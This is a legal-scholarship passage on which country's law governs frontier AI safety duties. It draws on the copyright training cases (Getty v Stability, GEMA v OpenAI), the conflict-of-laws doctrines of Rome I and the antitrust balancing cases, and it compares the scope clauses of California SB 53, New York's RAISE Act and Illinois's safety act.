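The English test gives no guidance on which set of weights to use. Judges developed it to find the law governing a bargain, and they weighed facts by how much those facts revealed about the bargain. The American test at least lets courts address the question, because section 6 of the *Restatement (Second)* directs them to consider the policies behind each state's law. If a statute is meant to prevent dangerous releases, that is a reason to prefer the control weights, while the harm weights better fit a statute meant to compensate victims. A court could then apply California law to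 one issue and German law to another in a case about the same break-in.

### Split training, copied weights and published weights

The example gives each activity one location, but real developers often spread an activity across several. If a developer divides a training run equally between Texas and New Mexico, each gets two of the four training points under the equipment weights, and Ireland wins with three, although inference hasn't changed. If the developer also spreads inference evenly over six European countries, as AWS's EU profile allows, Ireland is left with half a point, and Texas, New Mexico and California tie at two. A simpler approach would be to follow the American commentary, which gives little weight to an evenly split place of performance. This would remove training and inference from the calculation almost entirely.

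Even a developer that runs its main training at one site may train in stages, first collecting and cleaning data, then running the main training, and then training the model further to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. The later stages may matter as much for safety as the earlier ones, and the developer could carry them out on a smaller cluster in another country. Poesen applies this logic to copyright in *Which Country’s Copyright Law Governs the Training and Development of Generative AI*, arguing that the process can involve several infringing acts and that a court should, in principle, find the governing law for each separately.

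If the developer had put the model's weights online and the New York business had downloaded them and run the agent on its own machines, Ireland would drop out and its points would go to New York. New York would then tie with Germany under the harm weights and with Texas under the equipment weights. California would still lead by six to three under the control weights, but that score describes the situation only up to the moment of release, after which the developer cannot watch the agent, correct the model or switch it off. It seems more accurate to say that California has the closest connection with the decision to publish, and New York with the running of the agent.

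### Copyright cases and the place of training

Courts have not yet had to decide which state's safety rules govern a training run, but they have had to decide whose copyright law does, because developers copy enormous numbers of protected works to train a model. Poesen describes the usual starting point in the EU and most other legal systems as territorial. A copyright owner who relies on a country's law has to show an infringing act in that country, so the copyright law of the place of training governs the copying done there.

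*Getty Images v Stability AI* shows how much can depend on where a model was trained. Getty, a photograph agency, sued the maker of the image generator Stable Diffusion in England. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), Getty alleged that Stability had downloaded and stored its images on computers in the United Kingdom during training. Stability replied that all of its training computers were abroad and asked the court to reject the claim without a trial, but the judge refused. *Copyright infringement and AI insights from Stability AI v Getty*, by the Canadian lawyer Sookman (2025), reports that Getty had no evidence of copying in the United Kingdom and dropped the training claim early in the trial. The High Court therefore never decided whether such training would have been lawful in England. A regulator relying on the place of training could have similar trouble proving it, since the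 developer and its cloud provider hold the records.

Getty's second argument relied on British copyright law's liability for importing an "infringing copy", which includes an imported article whose making would have infringed copyright if it had taken place in the United Kingdom. In November 2025, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that a model could be an article even though it is intangible, but she held that an infringing copy must at some time have contained a copy, and that Stable Diffusion's weights never had. An expert's figures helped to explain why, since the dataset took up about 220 terabytes and the weights of the early versions fit in a 3.44-gigabyte file.

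The judge gave Getty permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy". Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* previewed the Court of Appeal hearing in November 2026. Popple and Acton (2026) note that a Getty victory might have limited effect. Users of the downloadable version bring the weights into the United Kingdom, but the web version runs on servers elsewhere, so presumably nobody imports anything. Stability could then avoid the problem by offering only the web version. If so, the result would depend on the location of the weights, which the developer could choose.

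The same judgment has some bearing on the customer factor. Getty won a narrow trade mark claim over images that reproduced its marks. University of London's *AI, Copyright and the Limits of UK Law* (2026) explains that the court held Stability responsible for those images, rather than the users who typed the prompts, because Stability had selected the training data and built and operated the system. That gives limited support for weighting the developer's home more heavily than the user's, because a business that gives an agent tools and passwords does more than type a prompt.

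A Munich court reached a different result a week after the Getty judgment. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters and publishers, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known songs. TechnoLlama's *Victory for GEMA in Germany against OpenAI* notes that the models, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, were available in Germany. Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*, reports the court's central finding that OpenAI reproduced the lyrics both when the model memorized them and when the chatbot delivered them to a user. The law firm CMS adds that the court applied the German Copyright Act to both reproductions. The court found that a German exception for data mining did not cover either, though Meese reports that it did cover the copying needed to assemble the training data.

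The location of the weights matters more under the Munich reasoning than under the English judgment. If a model contains song lyrics, copying the weights to a server also copies the lyrics there, and a developer that serves the model from six countries may have made a copy in each. The two courts did not necessarily disagree about the facts, because Getty never alleged that Stable Diffusion stored its photographs. The Munich ruling came from a court of first instance, and OpenAI has decided to appeal, according to MLex's *OpenAI appeal of German copyright ruling looks to focus on 'memorization' question*.

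Neither judgment applied the court's own copyright law to training that the court found had taken place abroad. Claims about outputs avoid this difficulty because a chatbot's answer reaches a user in an identifiable country. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that an adviser to the EU's highest court has suggested that Google could be liable for copyright-infringing answers from its Gemini models. Such opinions do not bind the court.

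### The French proposal: the country where the model is marketed

*Rapport de mission sur la loi applicable* (Azzi and El Hage, 2025) goes further than the judgments. It was written for the CSPLA, which advises the French culture minister on copyright. The ministry had asked which country's law governs the training of models sold in the EU, since the same works are available everywhere and several national laws might apply to them at once.

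DDG's *Applicable Law and Generative AI* (2025), a law firm's summary, explains the report's reasoning. The report rejects any rule based on the location of servers, data centers or copying as unpredictable and unworkable when a developer uses many sites. It treats training and output as one process, since nobody trains a model except to use the results. When a wrong's cause and damage occur in different countries, which lawyers call a complex tort, courts often apply the law of the place of damage. The report locates the damage where users receive the model's output, and concludes that the law of the country where the developer markets the model should decide even whether the earlier copying was lawful. These are the two professors' views, and they do not bind any court.

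Applying the law of the place where a model is marketed is attractive for safety because marketing is hard to move. A developer that wants German customers has to sell in Germany, wherever it keeps its computers. That law would also cover all the training sites, so a court would not have to deal with each one separately.

The proposal fits the example less well. The report can treat the place of damage and the place of use as the same because its subject is AI output that reaches users in a market. In the example they differ, because the developer marketed the model to a business in New York and the damage occurred in a German hospital that was not using it. New York law would apply based on where the users are, and German law based on where the damage occurred. The reasoning behind the proposal does not settle which matters more when the victim is a bystander.

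Marketing also does not lead to a single law, because a model on sale in eighty countries has eighty places of marketing. This may be tolerable for copyright, since each country's law can deal with the losses in its own market. Training is harder to divide because the developer usually trains a model only once. If the market countries disagree about how to do it, the developer must satisfy the strictest of them, train a separate version, or stay out of some markets. Rättzén (2024), in *Location Is All You Need*, warns that if other countries extend their copyright rules abroad, as happened with data privacy, developers could face several conflicting laws for the same act of training.

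### Moving to a more favorable law

The main argument against a place-of-training rule is that it encourages offshoring. Poesen gives the example of EU copyright law, which lets owners opt out of having their works used to train commercial models. A developer can avoid the opt-out by training in the United States, where the more general "fair use" test applies, and then sell the finished model in Europe. Milejska describes a German owner who sues an American developer in Germany, where the court finds that the copying took place entirely on American servers. The court must then apply American law and dismiss the claim if the copying was fair use. The developer might still owe a penalty under the EU's AI Act, whose rules on market access are separate from the owner's claim.

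Developers will not necessarily move just because they can. Rättzén argues that they can relocate datasets and staff almost anywhere with little difficulty, but acknowledged in 2024 that no such shift had yet appeared. The article quotes OpenAI telling the US Patent and Trademark Office that copyright barriers could "drive innovation to a foreign jurisdiction". This is evidence that OpenAI had considered the possibility, but the company also had an interest in influencing a government that was thinking about the rules.

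For frontier models, "little difficulty" is too strong. A developer can move data in days, but not a site with a million processors and its power supply. Offshoring is more likely to affect the next data center than the existing one. If Texas imposed expensive safety rules on training, the developer would probably finish its current run in Abilene and look at New Mexico or the Gulf states for the next one, provided enough chips and electricity were available there. The developer can copy weights to another country within hours, however, so a rule based on their location would offer very little protection against a developer that wanted to avoid it.

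Applying the law of the place of training can also discourage investment without protecting anyone. The law firm Mills & Reeve suggests that the Getty judgment may be a disincentive to train models in the United Kingdom, since a developer that trains abroad can sell there with less legal risk. A state that regulated only the training within its borders would have the same problem with safety, because developers would train elsewhere and bring the finished model back.

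Parties could also manipulate other factors. Poesen notes that under a rule based on the server from which the developer copied the works, copyright owners could move their works to a country with favorable law. A rule based on the developer's home would give the developer a reason to move. Several scholars think the AI Act already solves the problem, because it requires developers that sell general-purpose models in the EU to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. Poesen doubts this, since a duty to have a policy does not change the territorial reach of the law. Quintais (2025), in *Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality*, thinks the Act leaves much room for interpretation, and Poesen cites Quintais as sharing the territorial view.

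International treaties allow a country to act against imported goods made abroad by a process patented in that country. Rättzén suggests that copyright treaties could adopt a similar rule for models. An equivalent safety rule would let developers train anywhere, but the state would refuse to admit a model if its training would have broken the state's own rules. Getty's second argument relied on British wording of roughly this kind, and it failed because the judge did not think the model was a copy. A state enforcing a safety rule would not need to show that the model was a copy, but it would need reliable evidence of what the developer had done abroad.

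Poesen suggests either looking at the effects in each country or letting courts weigh the connecting factors. The weighing would be modelled on Article 3:603 of the CLIP Principles, rules for cross-border intellectual property disputes proposed by a group of European scholars. Its factors include the infringer's habitual residence and place of business, the location of the infringing activities, and the place of damage. In the example, residence and place of business point to California, the location of the activities to Texas or Ireland, and the place of damage to Germany. A court would still have to decide how much weight to give each factor.

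## Where the analogy with contracts fails

Safety rules protect people who are not party to any contract, several rules can apply to the same conduct, and they apply before anything goes wrong. Officials enforce them, and usually apply only their own state's law. Each of these differences from a contract is an objection to using the closest-connection test for safety, although some of the objections have good answers.

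### The people at risk agreed to nothing

The developer and its New York customer chose to deal with each other. Either could have read the terms, asked for a different governing law or declined the deal. The German hospital had no such opportunity, and had probably never heard of either company.

This objection is easy to overstate, because the last step of the test doesn't depend on agreement either. Courts also choose a law when no contract exists. *The Public-Private Distinction in the Conflict of Laws* (Dodge, 2008) discusses *Babcock v. Jackson* (1963), in which a passenger was injured in a car accident in Ontario. She and the driver both lived in New York. An Ontario statute barred her claim against him, but New York's highest court applied New York law, because Ontario had passed its statute to protect Ontario drivers and their insurers from fraudulent claims, and this driver was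 from New York.

The objection is stronger against connecting factors that the developer controls, such as the location of its headquarters, processors or weights, because the hospital can't bargain over them or refuse to sign. European contract law already makes an exception when one party has little say. *Regulation (EC) No 593/2008* (2008), the official text of Rome I, applies the law of a consumer's home country to a contract with a business that directs its activities there. The parties may choose another law, but the consumer keeps any protections that the home country does not let people waive. A provider therefore gains little by imposing a distant law on European consumers, which may be why nearly all the AI services in the analysis of terms described earlier accept the consumer's local law. Consumers keep these protections even after clicking "I agree", so a bystander who agreed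 to nothing has an even stronger claim to them.

### Several safety duties can apply at once

A court needs one law for each question in a contract dispute. If California law enforces a clause limiting the developer's liability and New York law voids it, the court must choose between them to decide whether the clause limits what the customer can recover. This holds even under Rome I, which lets the parties choose different laws for different parts of a contract.

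A developer can be subject to several states' safety rules at once. If California required it to test a model for its ability to help make weapons and Germany required a test for its ability to break into computers, the developer could run both tests, and nobody would need to decide which state had the closer connection. Similarly, a company that sells the same food in two countries can follow both countries' labelling rules.

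One reasonable objection is that complying with many laws at once is costly. Svantesson uses the term "hyper regulation" for a situation in which the laws that apply to someone are too complex to obey and there is a real risk that a state will enforce at least some of them. Frontier developers are not obviously in this position yet, because a company that can pay to train a frontier model can probably afford lawyers in a dozen countries. A small company that adapts a published model might already face this problem.

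A better reply is that two states' duties can contradict each other. Around 1980, in litigation over an alleged uranium cartel, a court in Chicago ordered companies to produce documents held abroad, though Canada and other countries had passed laws forbidding their production. The court said it would consider those laws only when deciding how to punish a company that disobeyed. A developer could face a similar dilemma if a German regulator demanded details of a model's weaknesses and the United States prohibited sending those details abroad. A rule for deciding which state's demand comes first would be useful. But it would need to settle only that conflict, and the developer could go on obeying the rest of both states' laws.

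### A bargain is fixed, but a model keeps changing

By the time a contract dispute reaches a court, the parties have usually settled the terms, and the judge looks back at them. Under Rome I, the court even determines a company's habitual residence as of the date the parties made the contract, so a later move makes no difference.

After releasing a model, the developer may train it further, give it new tools or move inference to another country, and the customer may change the agent's instructions. If a court identified the most closely connected state at release, its answer could soon be out of date, but an answer given after the break-in would come too late to guide the testing.

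The contrast with contracts is not complete. Companies perform long contracts for years without going to court, and often amend the terms. Under Rome I they can change the governing law after signing, provided they don't harm third parties' rights. A legislature could also borrow the idea of a fixed date and have courts and regulators assess the facts as they stood on the day of each major release. That would work fairly well for factors such as the location of the developer's headquarters and of the release decision, though "major release" would need a definition. It would not work for the victim's location, because the victim is unknown on that day. The timing objection is therefore mostly an objection to using the place of harm to decide which state's law sets the duties that apply before harm occurs, and is much weaker against using the place of control.

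### Courts rarely apply another state's public law

If the German authorities accepted that California had the closest connection with the model, they could not enforce California's safety statute. They could only drop the case and hope that California acted.

Dodge describes this as the difference between asking which law applies and asking whether the court's own law applies. An Illinois judge who decides that Mexican law governs an injury claim will apply Mexican law. But an American judge who decides that the American antitrust statute does not cover a foreign cartel will dismiss the case without considering whether the cartel broke another country's antitrust law.

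This practice comes from two old rules. Lord Mansfield said in 1775 that no country takes notice of another's revenue laws, and Chief Justice Marshall wrote in 1825 that no country's courts execute another's penal laws. In Dodge's account, both rules originally protected private rights from foreign governments. English judges wanted to let merchants enforce contracts for goods whose export another country had banned. Marshall was protecting slaveholders' property claims against foreign declarations that condemned the slave trade.

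The leading modern decision is the House of Lords' *Government of India, Ministry of Finance (Revenue Division) v Taylor and another* (1955). A company registered in the United Kingdom had traded in India, sold its business there and gone into liquidation. India claimed unpaid income tax, including tax on the gain from the sale. The Lords rejected the claim because it was for tax. Viscount Simonds, whom Tattersall quotes in *Extraterritoriality*, was "greatly surprised" by the suggestion that an English court should hear such a suit. According to the case summary *Government of India v Taylor*, Lord Keith explained that collecting a tax extends the sovereign power that imposed it, which would mean that India was trying to exercise its sovereign power in England.

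Hemler (2021), in *Improving Cross-Border Compliance by Applying Foreign Public Law in State-As-Party Cases*, finds that the rule against enforcing foreign public law mainly blocks claims in which a foreign state asserts a governmental power. An English court will readily consult another country's citizenship law to determine someone's nationality. Courts may also refuse to help people break a foreign law. In *Regazzoni v. K. C. Sethia (1944) Ltd* (1956), the Court of Appeal refused to enforce a contract for jute bags that the parties intended to ship from India and resell to South Africa, despite India's ban on such exports. The court held that recognizing India's ban in this way was different from enforcing it. A developer and a customer who agreed to evade a German safety law could expect an English court to treat their contract similarly.

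The rule has limits, but it extends well beyond taxes. In 1974 an English court refused to help a receiver appointed by an American court under US securities law, because it considered the American statute penal. In 1988 the Australian High Court refused to help the British government stop Australian sales of a memoir by a former MI5 officer. Hemler also describes a case in which a Danish liquidator sued in England and lost because the Danish tax authorities were the only creditors who would benefit. Germany therefore could not easily avoid the rule by having someone else sue on its behalf.

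If a German regulator fined the developer in the example, a California court would probably not collect the money. The regulator would need a treaty or a way to put pressure on the developer's business in Europe. A legislature can write a safety duty that applies worldwide, but its officials can usually enforce it only against people, assets or business within their territory.

#### Dodge's criticism

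Dodge criticized the rule against enforcing foreign public law in *Breaking the Public Law Taboo* (2002) and summarized his argument in 2008. Judges have said that foreign public law is too difficult to apply, but he argues that foreign tax law is no harder to apply than foreign contract law. They have worried that rejecting another government's law as unjust would offend it. Dodge replies that refusing to hear the claim at all is usually more offensive. Judges have also said that they should not advance another state's interests, but he argues that both states lose if neither helps the other, because tax evaders and cartels escape.

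The remaining justification is reciprocity. If American courts enforce Canadian antitrust law, they can't be sure that Canadian courts will enforce American antitrust law in return, and the United States will have given up something it could have bargained with. Dodge accepts this reason for refusing to help a foreign government, but not for turning away a private victim, because only governments can negotiate a treaty. On this approach, a court could apply a foreign antitrust law when someone harmed by a cartel sues for damages.

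Other scholars also doubt the rule. Walker, in *Foreign Public Law and the Colour of Comity*, asks why common law courts seem to pay so little attention to how the other country's courts treat similar claims if reciprocity is the only plausible justification for the rule. Clopton (2016), in *Judging Foreign States*, points out that American courts routinely pass judgment on foreign laws and legal systems in less prominent cases. Hemler goes further than Dodge and would let courts apply foreign public law even when the foreign state is a party. Hemler argues that a court applying a foreign rule acts on its own state's authority, so no foreign power is intruding, but still expects such cases to remain rare.

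Dodge's argument is persuasive, but adopting it would change less for AI safety than for antitrust. A company that overpaid a cartel has its own claim, whereas duties to test a model or publish a safety plan are usually owed to the state, so there may be no private plaintiff for a foreign court to help. The hospital could benefit if a German safety statute also gave victims a right to damages, but enforcing the regulator's fine abroad would still require a treaty.

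### What the California clause cannot remove

The California clause may not cover every claim, even between the developer and its customer. In *Krock v. Lipsay* (1996), a federal appeals court held that a generic clause did not cover a claim of fraudulent misrepresentation. Delaware courts may read a standard clause more broadly. If the customer alleged that the developer had lied about the agent's safety before the sale, the companies might still have to argue about which law governs.

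A safety regulator is not a party to the contract and can ignore its choice-of-law clause. A German official would check whether the relevant German or EU statute covered the developer, without considering which law governed the contract.

A contract dispute in which safety law matters is a harder case. Suppose that after the break-in a German authority lawfully orders the developer to cut off the agent. The developer obeys, and the customer sues it for breach of contract in a German court. Rome I requires the court to respect the choice of California law, under which the shutdown might be a breach.

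Article 9 of Rome I deals with this problem through overriding mandatory rules, which a country regards as "crucial" for safeguarding its public interests. They apply to any situation within their scope, whatever law governs the contract. Rome I doesn't restrict a court's use of its own state's overriding rules, so the German court could apply the safety law behind the order, and the developer would not have to pay damages for complying. *Overriding Mandatory Provisions* (Max-EuP 2012), an encyclopedia entry, explains that states don't let parties escape such rules by choosing another law because the rules serve public goals rather than the balance of interests between the parties.

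Not every compulsory rule is overriding, because under the regulation's preamble courts should interpret that category more narrowly than that of rules the parties cannot waive. If the parties to a business contract choose foreign law, ordinary non-waivable rules continue to apply only in limited cases, such as when everything else about the situation is in a single country. A rule entitling a business customer to a refund after an outage would probably not be overriding. A duty to stop a model that is attacking hospitals almost certainly would be, although the court would still have to check that the statute covers a developer in California.

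The result depends partly on where the customer sues. An EU regulation is part of the law of every member state, so an Irish court would treat an EU safety duty as its own law, but a purely German statute as foreign law. Under Article 9, a court may give effect to another country's overriding rules only if the parties have to perform, or have performed, the contract in that country and those rules make performance unlawful. In the example the developer serves the customer from Ireland, so the German statute might not qualify.

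The EU's Court of Justice addressed this limit in a 2016 judgment that Kronenberg (2018) discusses in *Foreign Overriding Mandatory Provisions under the Regulation (EC) No 593/2008*. Greece had cut public salaries during its debt crisis, and a teacher at a Greek state school in Nuremberg, whose contract was under German law, sued for the difference. The court held that German judges could not apply the Greek cuts as overriding rules unless Greece was the place of performance, but could consider them as a fact if German law allowed it. An Irish judge could likewise treat the German shutdown order as a fact that explains the developer's conduct.

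American courts do not follow Rome I. Under section 187 of the *Restatement (Second) of Conflict of Laws*, a court may disregard the parties' choice of law if it offends a fundamental policy of a state that has a materially greater interest and whose law would have governed without the clause. Germany would have trouble meeting the last condition, since neither company is there. A California court might therefore order the developer to compensate its customer. The German authority could still penalize the developer for keeping the agent running, so it would be sensible for the developer to comply with the authority's order and add an exception for legal orders to its terms.

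### Balancing state interests in antitrust cases

Public law came nearest to a closest-connection test in American antitrust cases. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibited conspiracies that restrain trade, including foreign trade, but did not specify how far it applied abroad. In 1909 the Supreme Court refused to apply it to a company's conduct in Central America, reasoning that whether conduct is lawful depends on the law of the place where it occurs. In 1945 a federal appeals court instead applied the Act to foreign agreements that the parties intended to affect American imports and that did so. Dodge shows that the courts borrowed each approach from the choice-of-law theory of the time.

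The Ninth Circuit's *Timberlane Lumber Co. v. Bank of America* (1976) borrowed from the *Restatement (Second)*. Timberlane, an Oregon lumber business, had set up companies in Honduras and bought an interest in a failed mill's plant there. It alleged that Bank of America and local competitors had conspired to drive it out. One of the alleged conspirators had obtained Honduran court orders against Timberlane's property, and guards and troops had temporarily shut down its milling. Timberlane estimated its losses at more than $5 million. The trial judge dismissed the case, partly for lack of a "direct and substantial effect" on American foreign commerce.

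The appeals court thought that looking only at effects ignored other nations' interests. It said that a court should first ask whether there was some actual or intended effect on American foreign commerce, and then whether the restraint was serious enough to violate the Act. If so, the court should decide whether applying American law was fair to other countries, by weighing:

- the degree of conflict with foreign law or policy
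- the parties' nationality and main places of business
- how far enforcement by either state could be expected to achieve compliance
- the importance of the effects on the United States compared with those elsewhere
- whether anyone intended to harm American commerce
- whether the harm was foreseeable
- the importance of the conduct in the United States compared with conduct abroad

The judges said that conflict of laws offered the right approach. They sent the case back to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California to do the weighing, and in 1983 that court dismissed it for lack of jurisdiction.

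The American Law Institute generalized the idea in 1987 in section 403 of the *Restatement (Third) of Foreign Relations Law of the United States*, the reasonableness rule mentioned earlier. Its eight factors included the activity's links to the regulating state's territory, that state's connections with the regulated person and with the people it wanted to protect, justified expectations, and other states' interests. If two states could both reasonably regulate but their rules conflicted, each was to weigh both states' interests and defer if the other's was "clearly greater".

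That last provision resembles a closest-connection test, but the result would be different. A court applying *Timberlane* either used American law or dismissed the case, and did not go on to apply Honduran law. Section 403 also assigned no weights to its factors. In the example, the developer's connections favor California and those of the people at risk favor Germany, so a judge would face the same choice between control and harm as before, with more factors to consider.

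### Why courts moved away from balancing

In *Hartford Fire Insurance Co. v. California* (1993), American plaintiffs accused London reinsurers, companies that insure other insurers, of conspiring to restrict the cover available in the United States. The reinsurers replied that British law regulated them and allowed what they had done. The Supreme Court let the claims go ahead by five votes to four. The majority saw no conflict, because British law did not require the reinsurers to do what American law prohibited, so they could have obeyed both. Justice Scalia, dissenting, weighed the section 403 factors and would have found the American claim unreasonable.

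The majority's approach leaves little room for balancing the states' interests, since it is usually possible to obey both sets of rules. A developer that can satisfy both California's and Germany's safety rules would therefore have to do so, even if one of those states has only a modest interest.

In *F. Hoffmann-La Roche Ltd. v. Empagran S.A.* (2004), companies in Australia, Ecuador, Panama and Ukraine sued in the United States over a worldwide vitamin cartel. The Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act did not cover their claims, on the assumption that their losses were independent of any harm in the United States. Justice Breyer relied on a principle that courts should read ambiguous statutes to avoid unreasonable interference with other nations. This principle resembles section 403, but as Dodge notes, Breyer rejected weighing the factors case by case as "too complex to prove workable".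 The Court instead interpreted the statute for a whole class of claims.

The *Restatement (Fourth)* of 2018 no longer treats reasonableness as a duty under international law. Ryngaert had found only two court or agency decisions that supported such a duty, a German merger decision of 1982 and *Empagran*. In the *Wood Pulp* case of 1988, the EU's highest court refused to limit EU competition law on this ground. Some lower American courts still balance interests when they interpret particular statutes.

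Balancing was slow and hard to predict. In *Timberlane*, the company waited until 1983 to learn that American law did not cover events of the early 1970s. Such a delay would be a serious defect in a safety rule. Judges may also favor their own state. Ryngaert warns that under the American approach, interference with another country can count as reasonable if it advances a legitimate American interest, even when the other country's interest is greater.

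Dodge objects that courts claimed to be finding out what Congress intended when Congress had said nothing useful, which let the courts make policy without admitting it. He would have judges openly take responsibility for the rules, as they do in private law. For safety statutes, it would be better for legislatures to say how far their laws reach.

### What survives

The contacts used in contract cases remain useful even where the analogy fails. Those cases, *Timberlane*, section 403 and the copyright principles discussed earlier use overlapping lists: where the people in control are, where they acted, where the effects fall, and whom the law is meant to protect. *Timberlane* adds a factor that contract lawyers rarely need, the state's ability to make the company comply. This matters a great deal for AI because a state where the developer has no staff, servers or customers may be unable to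 enforce its safety law. A legislature can choose from this list in advance and write its choice into a scope clause.

The requirement of a real connection also carries over from contract law, but as a minimum that several states can meet at once. Svantesson would require a state to have a substantial connection and a legitimate interest, and would also balance competing interests, much as some courts can decline a case that belongs elsewhere. The minimum can be lower than a contract lawyer would expect. The developer's incorporation in Delaware counted for almost nothing in identifying the closest connection, but nationality is a traditional basis for making law, so the United States could regulate the developer on that ground alone.

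## Which models each safety law says it covers

Whether a safety statute applies depends on its scope clause, not on the closest-connection test. The statute covers any developer or model that meets the clause's conditions, even if another state has a much closer connection with the model.

The laws that currently matter most to frontier developers are those of California, New York and Illinois, the EU's AI Act, and South Korea's AI Basic Act. The three US laws impose nearly the same duties but differ in how far they apply outside their own states.

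### What the three US laws require

California's law, SB 53, came first, and the other two copy most of its definitions. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The developer's later fine-tuning counts towards the total. A "large" frontier developer, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Because the definition depends on how much computing the person itself has used or intends to use, a business that buys access to a finished model, like the New York customer in the example, is not a frontier developer.

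Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model, report critical safety incidents to the state, and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A large frontier developer must also publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it decides whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, reduces that risk, protects unreleased weights, and manages the dangers of using its own models internally. It must also send summaries of its internal-use assessments to the state, normally every three months.

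"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

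None of the three laws prescribes a particular safety test. SB 53 requires developers to explain whether and how they manage these risks, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025). One framework can therefore satisfy all three states. Gluck, in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, notes that California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each topic, while New York requires it to describe how it "handles" each topic. Gluck suspects that the difference may have no practical effect.

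According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*, the bill that New York's legislature first passed would have gone further and barred a developer from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor's amendments removed this ban. A developer can publish the same document for three states, but if one state bans a model that the others allow, the developer has to withdraw it from at least part of its market.

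Only the state attorney general can sue for the main penalties, which reach $1 million per violation in California and $3 million for repeat violations in New York and Illinois. In all three states, these penalties apply only to large frontier developers, so a company below the revenue threshold has duties but does not face these penalties for breaching them.

### California: no territorial limit in the text

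SB 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026. Its definitions begin with "a person", and nothing in the text requires that person to have an office, computers or users in California. An earlier California law on training data applies to systems that a developer makes "publicly available to Californians", according to the bill digest in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), but SB 53 has no equivalent phrase.

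When a California statute doesn't say whether it applies outside the state, California courts usually presume that it doesn't. In *Sullivan v. Oracle* (2011), instructors who lived in other states sued the software company under California's unfair competition law for unpaid overtime, including for work done outside California. Littler, an employment law firm, reports that the state supreme court found no sign in the statute's language or legislative history that the legislature meant it to cover conduct elsewhere, and applied the presumption. Gibson Dunn (2011) notes that plaintiffs had several times persuaded courts to apply California law to a nationwide group of claimants because the defendant had its headquarters there. Oracle also had its headquarters in California, but the claim for work outside the state still failed. The court reasoned that the violation was the failure to pay, not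 the adoption of a bad pay policy in California.

This reasoning suggests looking at where each regulated act takes place. The developer in the example writes its framework, decides on releases and prepares its reports in California, so the presumption gives it no defence. A developer based in France with Californian users is a harder case. Its duty to publish a transparency report arises when it makes a model available to others, and if some of them are Californians, applying SB 53 is hardly extraterritorial. But the duty to send summaries to California of how it uses its models inside its Paris office looks very much like regulation of conduct abroad, so a court could enforce the first duty but not the second.

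The evidence that the legislature wanted a wider reach is weak. Gluck writes that SB 53 was "explicitly framed to go beyond state borders", relying on Governor Newsom's signing message. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes that message as presenting the law as a blueprint for other states. Offering a law for other legislatures to copy is different from claiming that it binds people outside California. The committee analysis is slightly better evidence, because its examples of frontier models include R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. But R1 probably used far less than 10^26 operations, and the committee was using the term loosely. SB 53 also directs courts to construe it liberally to achieve its purposes, but the presumption ordinarily requires something clearer.

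### New York: a territorial clause for the whole law

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, has a territorial limit that California's law lacks. Under section 1425, in New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the act applies only to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York State". Pozza, Scott and White (2026), lawyers at Wiley Rein, report that the governor signed the original act on December 19, 2025, and the amendments on March 27, 2026, and that the law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

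The clause applies to models, not companies, so a developer with two frontier models, only one of which has any connection with New York, owes duties only for that one. The words "in part" make the connection easy to establish. If a few engineers in a Manhattan office fine-tune a model, the developer has arguably developed it partly in New York, even if the main training run took place in Texas. If staff there use an unreleased model to write code, that model is arguably operating in New York. The act could therefore cover models before their release, which matters because it also covers the risks of internal use.

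New York also bars a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a current disclosure statement listing its owners, offices and contacts. The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the ownership or other information changes, and pay a share of the regulator's costs. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day. The law exempts only universities in the state doing academic research and a public research computing project called Empire AI.

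### Illinois: a territorial clause for one duty

Governor Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on July 6, 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The bill's text, in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, contains the phrase "in whole or in part in this State" only in section 18, which requires large developers to file a disclosure statement. The sections on frameworks, transparency reports, audits and incidents contain no territorial limit.

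Section 18 follows New York's filing section almost word for word, but Illinois did not copy New York's separate scope clause, which was already law when the bill passed. A court would probably read the other duties to reach about as far as California's, because Illinois courts, like California's, presume that a statute stops at the state's borders. In *Avery v. State Farm* (2005), the Illinois Supreme Court held that the state's consumer fraud law covered only transactions that took place "primarily and substantially" in Illinois. One can argue, against this reading, that the legislature left the scope clause out deliberately so that the other duties would reach further.

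The Illinois act delays only two duties to January 1, 2028: having a framework, and hiring an independent auditor each year, which neither of the other states requires. Greenberg Traurig describes many of the substantive obligations as beginning in 2028, but the transparency reports, incident reports, disclosure filings, whistleblower protections and ban on misleading statements have no later date, so they start with the act on January 1, 2027. In 2027 a large developer must therefore summarize in its transparency report the assessments it made under its framework, a year before Illinois requires it to have one. In practice the developer will already have written a framework for California.

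### Is it enough that people in the state can use the model?

Law firms tend to treat a model's availability in a state as the test of whether that state's law covers it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the three laws amount to a de facto national standard, because developers will deploy and operate advanced models in those states and nationwide. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* advises companies that "do business in New York" and develop foundation models.

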